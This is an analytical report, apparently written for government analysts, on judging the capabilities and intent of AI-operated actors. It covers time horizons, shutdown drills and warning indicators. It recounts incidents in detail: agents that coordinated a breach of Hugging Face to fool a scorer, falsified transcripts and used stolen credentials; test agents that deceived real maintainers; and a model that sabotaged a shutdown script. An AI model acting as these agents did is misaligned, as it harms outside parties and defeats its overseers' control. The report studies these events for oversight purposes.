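Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so analysts often convert them into human working time. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed the standard measure, the 50 percent time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the time skilled humans take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

METR, which maintains the measurements, explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks it pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the work, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

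p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR, November 20, 2026). The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. In the 2025 paper, the leading model, o3, had a horizon of around 110 minutes.

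If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human just under seven hours, and 25 percent of the time on tasks that take 81 hours. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR compares models with people who are new to a project, and an experienced employee who already knew the system might need much less time for the same task.

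METR's time horizons are less certain than their rate of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. METR also had to replace its older tasks because they had become too easy for models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's time horizon chart might soon be obsolete, and in May METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

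The growth rate mostly determines how long an assessment stays useful to a government. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold in a year and roughly threefold in six months. An actor that always switches to the newest model can make a careful assessment outdated before officials finish circulating it. IAPS wrote that fully autonomous hacking systems might be feasible before the end of the decade, but it was extrapolating from slower trends, in which abilities doubled every seven or eight months.

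### Checkable work and judgment

METR's headline figure covers tasks with answers a computer can check, and models do worse on other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded at 46 percent of its researchers' tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing some kinds of code. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR asked models to design evaluations it could use in its research and judged none of them good enough.

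This gap probably affects operational abilities more than offensive ones. An agent that tries a stolen password learns at once whether it works, but one trying to survive for months has to decide whom to trust, when to stay quiet and how much risk to take, and it may not discover its mistakes until someone removes it. Analysts should therefore expect the actors they meet to be better at breaking into systems than at surviving for long, which fits the cases so far.

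Reliability is also more important when an agent has to stay hidden. If an operation has 20 steps and a mistake at any one of them would expose it, the agent needs to get each step right about 97 percent of the time to have an even chance of finishing unnoticed. A 50 percent time horizon is weak evidence that an agent can do this. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks.

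An attacker that doesn't mind being noticed can try again after it fails. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that AI makes attempts take so few resources that a tiny chance of success on each may be enough, provided that success is easy to recognize. Retrying has limits, though. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, a single attempt would work on 50 percent of all tasks, and unlimited attempts would raise that to only 67 percent. An attacker may therefore be stuck if it needs to get into one particular network, but otherwise it can move on to an easier one.

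### Why a test score is usually a floor

When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor tools, too little time or confusing instructions. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of drawing out a model's best performance. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose and adjust the software around the model before it runs the full test. Afterwards, it checks whether the model had enough computing budget to finish. In an account of agent tests that several governments ran together, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites an earlier finding that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

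Suppose a model could complete 60 percent of intrusion tasks with the best available tools, but the tester's weaker tools make it fail a third of those tasks. It will score 40 percent. The tester can accurately report that the model can do at least 40 percent of the tasks, but it would be a serious mistake to treat that score as the model's limit, because a hostile group with months to improve its tools might recover the other 20 points.

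A model might also underperform on purpose, for instance because it recognizes that it is being tested. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked for this when it evaluated GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, got OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading, and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. A government will rarely get that much help from an actor it suspects.

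Scores can also be too high, so a score is a lower bound on ability only if the successes behind it are real. The review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating, and METR has people examine suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary.

Good elicitation can be dangerous because testers may relax safeguards to achieve it, as OpenAI and the UK institute did. The UK institute is now introducing tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and revised methods, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. The tradeoff seems sensible, but testers who restrict an agent's internet access can't see everything it would do with full access, so some scores will fall further below the model's true ability.

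Officials often cannot test the suspected actor directly. If it runs on an open-weight model, they can download and test the same model. Otherwise, they have to estimate a range for its capabilities. The lower bound is what the actor has already done, though it may be capable of more, since an intruder uses only as much skill as the target demands. Officials can base the upper bound on the strongest models the actor might plausibly have. Public models may set that bound too low because unreleased models can be stronger, as OpenAI's research model was.

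### Defensive capacity

A skilled attacker can be easy to stop, and a crude one can be very hard. The Morris worm of 1988 was a simple program that copied itself from machine to machine, yet it infected roughly a tenth of the computers then on the internet. Analysts should therefore estimate defensive capacity separately. Four features account for most of it:

- **Dispersal.** A single order can shut down an actor in one data center. Copies spread across ten countries may require ten governments to act.
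- **Reserves.** Money, spare accounts and stored copies allow an actor to recover from losses.
- **Concealment.** Responders can't remove copies that they can't find.
- **Dependence on suppliers.** An agent that uses a commercial model stops working when the vendor closes its account. One that runs an open-weight model has no such vendor, but it still needs computing power, electricity and usually some way to pay for them.

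These features partly conflict. An actor that spreads to more hosts depends on more suppliers and gives defenders more places to detect it. A stored copy that does not communicate is well hidden, but it cannot help the other copies until it starts running.

Defensive capacity also depends on who is responding. A simple model shows how much. Suppose an actor starts with N₀ copies. Each day the number grows by a share g, and responders remove a share r:

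N = N₀ × (1 + g − r)ᵗ

where t is the number of days. Take 100 copies that spread by 10 percent a day. A government that removes 8 percent a day faces about 181 copies after 30 days. A government that removes 15 percent a day faces about 21. The actor is identical in both cases, but only one government is winning.

The model assumes that both rates stay constant and apply to the same count at the start of each day, that every copy is equally easy to find, and that the actor never runs out of computers. None of these assumptions would hold exactly in practice, and nobody has measured either rate for a real population of agents. The numbers only illustrate how sensitive the outcome is to the difference between the two rates.

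Suppliers can also do a lot to slow the spread. Suppose the slower government still removes only 8 percent of copies a day but persuades cloud companies to check new customers more carefully, which cuts the daily spread from 10 percent to 4 percent. After 30 days about 29 copies remain, so it has done almost as well as the government that removes copies nearly twice as fast.

Speed matters most when responders can remove only a fixed number of copies a day, perhaps because they have limited trained staff. A team that can remove 15 copies a day will clear the original 100 in about 12 days. If it starts five days late, it faces 161 copies, which add 16 on the first day, and it falls further behind every day even though neither side's skill has changed.

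A five-day delay is plausible if nobody has decided in advance who is in charge. *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, February 2026) reported that only China had a national plan for responding to an AI crisis. Other countries would have had to adapt plans for ordinary cyberattacks.

Governments can normally make up for slow removal by threatening the people behind an attack with arrest or retaliation. This may still work when a state or a gang directs the agents. Generous and colleagues warn that a powerful AI outside human control might be impossible to deter or threaten, in which case governments would have to rely almost entirely on removing it and cutting off its supplies.

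### When defenses look like preparations for attack

A government will worry if it estimates that an actor can defend itself well, but many harmless actors also protect themselves. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this difficulty in relations between states in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978). The steps a state takes to make itself safer can make its neighbors less safe. The neighbors arm in response, and every state may end up worse off even if none wanted to fight.

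Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Very dangerous, because even peaceful states have reason to strike early | States alarm one another, but can often be secure without threatening others |
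| **Preparations look different** | Aggression may pay, but peaceful states can show that they are peaceful | Safest, because states can protect themselves without causing alarm |

A fortress is the classic defensive measure because it cannot cross a border. Few of the measures that protect an AI-operated actor are so clearly defensive. Spare copies on rented servers could be insurance against a power failure or a base for later attacks. Encrypting messages between agents keeps both thieves and investigators from reading them. According to an IAPS article in Just Security, systems built to defeat an adversary's defenses are the most likely to be able to resist being switched off. The article also describes cyberspace as already favoring attackers, because people have historically found and exploited flaws faster than defenders could fix them, but it leaves open which way autonomous agents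 will shift the balance. On that reading, AI-operated actors belong in the most dangerous box of Jervis's table, where attackers have the advantage and offensive measures are hard to tell from defensive ones.

An operator can make its agents seem less threatening by keeping backups on its own declared machines, rather than on other people's computers, and by letting outsiders see who can stop the agents. Such backups are closer to purely defensive, since they protect the service without extending its reach.

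The analogy with states is limited. Jervis wrote about governments that accept, at least in principle, that other governments have a right to defend themselves. Nobody has agreed that an AI agent has a similar right, although the company or state that owns it may well have one. The security dilemma also arises because each side reacts to the other's fears, and an agent pursuing a fixed task might not react to them at all.

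### Is resistance to shutdown a defense or a threat?

Resistance to shutdown is the hardest case to assess. If an agent that protects a power company's network obeys every order to stop, an intruder can disable it by forging one. The company would want the agent to ignore forged orders, just as it would want a guard to ignore a stranger who told him to go home. On this view, resistance is ordinary security, and a government that treats it as hostile will push companies toward systems that criminals can turn off.

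The opposing view is that being able to stop an agent makes its other faults tolerable. If people can interrupt an agent in time, including the power company's, they can correct a wrong instruction or a badly designed goal. If the agent resists interruption, for whatever reason, every other mistake becomes lasting. A missed threat also becomes much more harmful, because a government that misjudged the agent would have no easy way to recover.

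Both views are persuasive, but about different cases, depending on whose orders the agent resists. An agent is defending itself in the ordinary sense if it rejects forged or unauthorized orders but stops promptly when its operator tells it to. If it resists its own operator, it is a threat even if it means no harm, because nobody is left who can correct it.

Suppose another state's AI agents stop whenever their own ministry tells them to, but withstand every US attempt to disable them. US officials would have good reason to worry, much as they would about a rival's air defenses. The agents' resistance would be part of that state's capabilities, and officials would still have to judge the state's intentions.

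### Stand-down drills

An operator may say that its agents will stop when told to without ever having tested this. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, in which the organization orders its agents to stop, then confirms that they have lost access to all systems and ceased all activity. The article advises organizations, especially those in national security and critical infrastructure, not to give agents access to their systems until the agents have passed the drill.

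The drill has to cover more than the model's reply, because the framework around the model determines which actions the agent can take. A model may reply that it has stopped while a job it started earlier is still running. Testers therefore need to check accounts, running programs and network activity.

Assessors also need to run the drill on agents as a group. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Testing the agents one at a time could easily have missed this coordination. A larger fleet is also harder to stop simply because of its size. If each agent obeys a stop order 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,200 stop is only about 30 percent. Agents that share messages may not be independent,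 and one that failed to stop could pass work to the rest.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency already requires government bodies that retire an AI system to shut down its individual agents securely. But retirement is usually planned and unhurried, and a shutdown drill is more informative if the order arrives when the agents have nearly finished a task.

Passing a few drills is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that ignores one stop order in a hundred still has a 74 percent chance of passing 30 drills in a row. An agent might also recognize a drill and behave differently in a real emergency. A drill also reaches only the agents the organization knows about, so it would miss a copy running on someone else's computer.

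People can fail as well, as OpenAI's staff did in June when they let a suspicious test run continue. A better drill would start with the warning and let the staff decide whether to order a stop, because a drill that starts with the order would not have caught that mistake.

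## Judging what the actor intends

A shutdown drill can show whether agents stop when told to, but it reveals little about what they will do the rest of the time. To predict that, analysts have to judge the actor's intent, which for an AI-operated actor can mean three things.

An AI agent's intent can mean its principal's instructions, which is the sense closest to what intent means for an army or a gang. It can also mean a goal that the agent adopts on its own because it looks useful for finishing a task, such as getting someone's password. A third sense is a stable disposition that the model acquired in training and carries into every task, such as a readiness to break rules when it is stuck. When analysts say that an agent wants or believes something, they are summarizing its conduct and written reasoning, and they don't have to assume that it has feelings.

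These kinds of intent call for different remedies. Suppose agents have stolen a bank's customer records. If their principal ordered the theft, the principal could order another using a different model. If the agents took the records because they seemed useful for some other task, the stealing will probably end when the task does. But if the model tends to steal whenever it is stuck, every company that uses it has the same problem, and arresting one operator will do little to solve it.

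### What counts as evidence

Investigators are most familiar with evidence about an agent's instructions, because they already gather it when they try to identify the agent's principal. To identify a goal the agent adopted while working, they need a record of its actions and, ideally, the reasoning it wrote out.

A disposition is harder to establish, because the same conduct can fit more than one. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, describes an experiment with a simple video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI player learned to reach it. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the player ignored it and kept going right. Its behaviour in training was equally consistent with seeking the coin and with simply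 going right, so researchers could tell the two apart only by testing it in a new situation.

Anyone who has the model can create such situations on purpose. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether models would let a script shut down their environment mid-task. In the initial trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. Telling the models more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage, but some models still did it. That suggests unclear instructions explain part of the behavior and something more persistent explains the rest.

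Accidents sometimes allow a similar comparison. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the open internet and broken into a real organization. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, so they had some reason to think their targets were part of the exercise. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), the oldest model recognized that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest, a research prototype, concluded that the target was real and stopped, although it had already gone further than Anthropic would have liked. These different responses suggest different dispositions, but three incidents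 are too few to rule out luck.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The fullest public evidence about the intentions of AI agents comes from an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, published their findings on August 26, 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

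OpenAI and the investigators planned a two-day visit to the company's offices, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received a copy of the agents' main message board, which had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The transcripts covered slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13.

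OpenAI's instructions were not hostile. In each exercise, OpenAI told an agent to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of text, and warned that other approaches would fail. But an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the exercises were unintentionally impossible to solve that way. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, found the message board and pooled their efforts.

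Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the exercises. They didn't think this would be enough, because they had inferred from a paper about the test that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. They therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, largely to look for clues. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

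To study motives, the investigators had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
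| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or earlier records for about 30 percent, though the two motives were often hard to tell apart. This revises early accounts such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, which described the goal as stealing test solutions.

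The finding is only partly reassuring. The agents were not seeking money or targeting Hugging Face's customers, and the agent that had coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in the attack when it found no link to the exercises. But their narrow motive did not make them cautious. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, although many wrote that it was outside the limits of their task and some asked whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

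The attack also depended on a false belief. An analyst who knew exactly what OpenAI had asked for and how it scored the test could easily have concluded that the agents had no reason to attack anyone.

### How far to trust the inquiry

OpenAI had considerable control over what the investigators could see and publish. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

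The seven questions the two sides had agreed on for the inquiry did not include whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how the behavior arose in training. All three concern disposition, so the inquiry is much better evidence of what the agents were trying to do that week than of what the same model would do elsewhere. For example, one researcher noted that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain why they accepted assignments from other agents so readily, but it was outside the inquiry's scope.

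Agents also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, for instance by making it look as if a command had produced a different result. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents wrote about fooling the scorer rather than people. The agents did not seem interested in altering their recorded reasoning. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler falsification.

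Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far more than the three investigators could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. Sol made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an AI analyst described an agent's proposed change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

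These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from the board itself, so a biased reader could not change it much. The breakdown of motives depends on an AI model's judgment of other agents' reasoning, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. Readers can reasonably accept that interest in the scorer was widespread and treat the 60 percent figure as rough.

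Critics objected that OpenAI, the company under investigation, had set the dates and could redact the report. Some said nobody should call the report independent, because METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. They wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a US plane crash. They mainly faulted OpenAI, and some praised the investigators' work.

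Wijk and colleagues concede in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

METR had asked for more access before the inquiry began. According to The Decoder, it proposed that independent researchers be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. For the most thorough investigations, it suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the behavior changes. Such access would allow investigators to study disposition directly. A government could perhaps compel a company on its own territory to grant this access, but it might get less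 from a foreign operator than METR got.

### Copies of one model with different aims

A thousand copies of a model do not necessarily act as one actor with one purpose. Copies start with the same dispositions because they have the same weights, but the Hugging Face agents had different exercises, computing budgets and information. An agent that thought it had already disqualified itself had less to lose by helping the others. Several such agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs but might reveal something about the scorer. One of them tried to delay, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

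The agents also set different ethical limits. One refused to take part in the attack because it judged it malicious. Another kept using stolen access but declined to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. The agent that had found the stolen credentials vetoed the idea as social engineering (deceiving people to gain access), so an analyst who had seen only the veto might have thought that agent was well behaved.

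Communication can also give separate agents a common aim. The agents began with individual exercises, but within three days hundreds of them were working on the same attack. While it was active, one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed work on to others. To predict what such a group will do next, analysts should therefore study its messages and coordinators.

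### The UK tests

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated networks, the hardest question was whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed on July 28 that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

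Of the 19 unauthorized actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent, and Sol in 1 of its 35, or about 3 percent. The other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 runs. These rates are limited evidence that the models differ in disposition, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

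In the most serious case, the agent that invented identities to push its malicious code kept deceiving people after someone publicly challenged the code. It edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone. It attributes the deception to persistence with a difficult task. Some evidence supports this, because errors in the prompts had led some agents to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. But other agents overstepped even though they had the instructions to solve it properly, so the errors cannot be the whole explanation. No one had told the agents to avoid social engineering either. AISI says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction.

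AISI had mixed evidence and could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If an agent lies to a software maintainer because it thinks the maintainer is a character in an exercise, correcting that belief might be enough to stop it, but if it knows the maintainer is real, the problem is its willingness to deceive. Mythos 5 is a hard case because, in Anthropic's incident, it noticed the evidence that its target was real and then explained that evidence away.

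Even a well-measured rate of misconduct may not apply outside the test. Suppose a model oversteps on 20 percent of tasks that look impossible and 1 percent of all others. In a test where 35 percent of the tasks look impossible, its overall rate is

0.35 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.01 ≈ 7.7 percent

In office work where only 2 percent look impossible, it is

0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 1.4 percent

The invented numbers illustrate how one disposition can produce very different records. To predict what an actor will do, analysts need to know what kind of work it will face.

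AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By October 1 it had tightened its controls and could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Seven indicators

Intelligence analysts have a method for cases where they cannot read an opponent's mind. In indications and warning, which US agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate events such as missile launches, they list the signs of a coming threat in advance and track which ones appear. An indicator is a sign to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it has appeared. IST adapted the method to loss of control over AI in February 2026 and proposed seven indicators. Applied to the incidents that followed that summer, they give roughly this picture:

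| Indicator | Hugging Face agents | UK test agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming: covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing aligned | Partly. Agents altered records to fool a scorer | Partly. One agent disguised its earlier activity |
| Manipulation: exploiting people or weak oversight, or working with other AI systems to get around controls | Yes. Agents coordinated to gain access | Yes. An agent used false identities to press a maintainer |
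| Deception: creating false beliefs in people | Yes. An agent gave malicious code a harmless description | Yes |
| Self-preserving behavior: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Little. Some agents risked their own runs | No clear case |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Yes. Agents used stolen credentials | Partly. Agents reused accounts that another had left |
| Goal misgeneralization: competently pursuing the wrong goal, as in CoinRun | Possibly. Agents pursued a passing score | Possibly |
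| Model and behavior drift: gradual loss of alignment after release | Not examined | Not examined |

The self-preservation row is the most surprising because some of the Hugging Face agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group, while many theories of dangerous AI predict that agents will protect themselves. An analyst who was waiting for signs of self-preservation would have missed one of the most serious incidents to date.

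The indicators also overlap. IST's description of scheming includes concealing reasoning, that of deception includes hiding capabilities, and that of self-preserving behavior includes concealing errors. One lie could therefore count as three indicators and raise the warning level, which partly depends on how many indicators appear together.

### Which warning level applies?

IST's scale has six levels, from 0 to 5:

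| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different real uses, two or more indicators together, or signs that grow more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
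| 5, emergency | Fundamental failure of control, with ineffective correction and large-scale harm |

Level 5 does not fit the summer's incidents, because staff could still stop the agents. The other levels are harder to apply. The Hugging Face agents were running in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but they broke into the working servers of a company that had nothing to do with the test. The scale does not cover tests that affect outside systems, though most of the summer's serious incidents did.

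The problem with Level 4 is that IST does not make clear whether a case has to meet all of the listed conditions. The Hugging Face breach involved concealment, real harm and at least three indicators, but it was not part of a widespread pattern in products that people use, so on a strict reading it does not meet the first set of conditions. It may still qualify under the second set, because the agents operated outside their limits and tampered with records that people use to oversee them.

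One of IST's examples has the same difficulty. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite orders to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide what it had done. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the event as isolated and quickly contained, which fits level 2. But they also find three indicators in it (deception, scheming and self-preserving behavior), along with concealment and harm, which are features of level 4.

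The summer's incidents together probably fit level 3 best, because agents from several developers overstepped in similar ways and two or more indicators appeared together. IST has taken no position on the current level. Officials who used the scale in a crisis could easily spend time arguing over which level applies, so they would do better to decide in advance whether an escaped test counts as real use and how many of the conditions a case has to meet.

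The scale also measures only loss of control, so a low level does not mean that an actor is safe. Agents that faithfully carry out a hostile government's orders might show none of the seven indicators. The levels describe the state of AI in general, so a government assessing one actor would have to adapt them.

### Whether to rely on intent at all

An older debate about states concerns whether governments should try to judge intentions at all. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argued in "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers" (2015) that great powers cannot be confident about one another's intentions, because only a few leaders know what a state intends and they have reasons to hide it. Other scholars had proposed judging intentions by a state's political system, weapons or past behavior, but Rosato found all of these unreliable, since hostile and friendly states may look alike.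 Even a correct judgment can become outdated when leaders or circumstances change. Many who share this view conclude that a prudent government should prepare for what other states are able to do, regardless of their apparent intentions.

The argument that intentions can change is even stronger for AI. A state may keep the same leaders for years, but an operator can change an agent's instructions in seconds and replace the model overnight. Present intentions, however, may be easier to study in AI than in states. A laboratory that holds a model can observe copies of it in a thousand different simulated crises, which no intelligence service can do with a foreign president. Agents also write down much of their reasoning, although the record may be incomplete or false.

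Judging threats by capability alone would make every strong actor an enemy. The political scientist Stephen Walt pointed out in the 1980s that states tend to form alliances against threats rather than simply against power. During the Cold War, most wealthy countries sided with the United States, the stronger superpower, because they considered the Soviet Union more dangerous. Alexander Wendt observed in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons worried Americans less than five North Korean ones would. Likewise, a government that looked only at capability would consider its own country's leading AI companies a greater threat than a criminal gang attacking its hospitals.

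Treating actors as threats because of their capability alone might make some of them more dangerous. Companies that expect a government to treat them as enemies have less reason to report that their agents have escaped, and in July 2026 contact between two companies solved the Hugging Face case. Capability is also a weaker basis for judgment than it first appears, because estimates of it are uncertain and soon outdated.

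Judging intent as well as capability can reduce false alarms, but analysts may then miss hostile actors. Suppose two of 100 highly capable actors are hostile. If analysts judge by capability alone, they treat all 100 as threats, and 98 are false alarms. If they also judge intent, and they recognize 80 percent of hostile actors and wrongly suspect 10 percent of harmless ones, the false alarms fall to about 10. But there is a 36 percent chance that they miss at least one of the two hostile actors, assuming their judgments about each are independent.

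Neither result is good enough to act on by itself. Capability is the better guide to which actors a government should watch and how well it should protect its own networks, because these precautions make sense even if the actor is friendly. Evidence of intent is more useful for choosing between a phone call, an inspection and an attack. The US military's definition of an indicator, which IST quotes, likewise covers information about an adversary's "intention or capability."

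Analysts who judge an AI system's intent should also specify the model, the instructions and the kind of work their judgment applies to. If any of these changes, they need to repeat the assessment, and until they do, the government should go back to planning around what the actor can do.

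## Testing a claim that the actor is harmless

The operator of a suspected actor will usually say that its agents are harmless, and the agents will probably say the same if asked. A hostile operator would give the same assurance, so officials learn almost nothing from it. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk because the speaker gives up nothing by making them.

An assurance is more useful if it contains details that investigators can check. They can compare a list of servers, accounts and dates with the victim's records, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials, but they can't check a statement that the agents mean no harm. Even accurate details about the past don't establish what the agents will do next. To judge that, officials need evidence that a hostile actor would find hard to supply.

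### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or action, such as a promise or a diplomatic note, whose meaning depends on an understanding between sender and receiver. Honest and dishonest governments can both send one. An index is evidence that observers believe is inherently linked to an actor's abilities or intentions, which makes it harder to fake. For example, an intercepted message between two generals is an index if they didn't expect anyone else to read it.

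Jervis warned that actors can manipulate an index once they learn that observers rely on it. For example, generals who suspect that someone is listening can stage a conversation.

AI is hard to test largely because a model that recognizes a simulation may behave well only because it is being tested. Testers use a model's conduct in a simulated crisis as evidence of its disposition, but good conduct meant for the testers is little better evidence than a promise to behave well.

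Signals can still be informative if sending them or going back on them would hurt the sender. In "Signaling Foreign Policy Interests" (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for a leader to make a threat believable. A leader can sink costs by spending resources upfront that they can't get back, for example by mobilizing troops. Or a leader can tie their own hands, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, tying hands serves leaders better on average, but it also makes war more likely because they can't easily back down.

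Fearon studied governments that want to look willing to fight, and in 2000 Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to governments that want to look peaceful. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. This was convincing because a government that planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those troops and tanks.

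A reassuring signal is useful only if a hostile actor expects to lose more by sending it than a harmless one does. Suppose an operator deposits $50 million with a neutral party and forfeits it if its agents attack anyone. A harmless operator with a 1 percent chance of forfeiting the deposit through an accident expects to lose $0.5 million, while a hostile one with a 60 percent chance of being caught expects to lose $30 million. If the government's trust is worth $10 million to each, only the harmless operator will pay the deposit. But a hostile intelligence service that values the access this trust brings at $100 million would also pay, so deposits screen out criminals better than states.

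### Which costs an AI-operated actor can bear

A company can bear most of the costs that Fearon had in mind, including the loss of money, customers, licenses and reputation. In a public reply to a critic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed safety measures that had been commercially costly, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had Mythos, its most capable class of models, in February 2026 but offered it only to selected partners for cyberdefense until its general release in June. Its biological safeguards are strict enough to block legitimate scientists, which competitors use as a selling point. It also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control.

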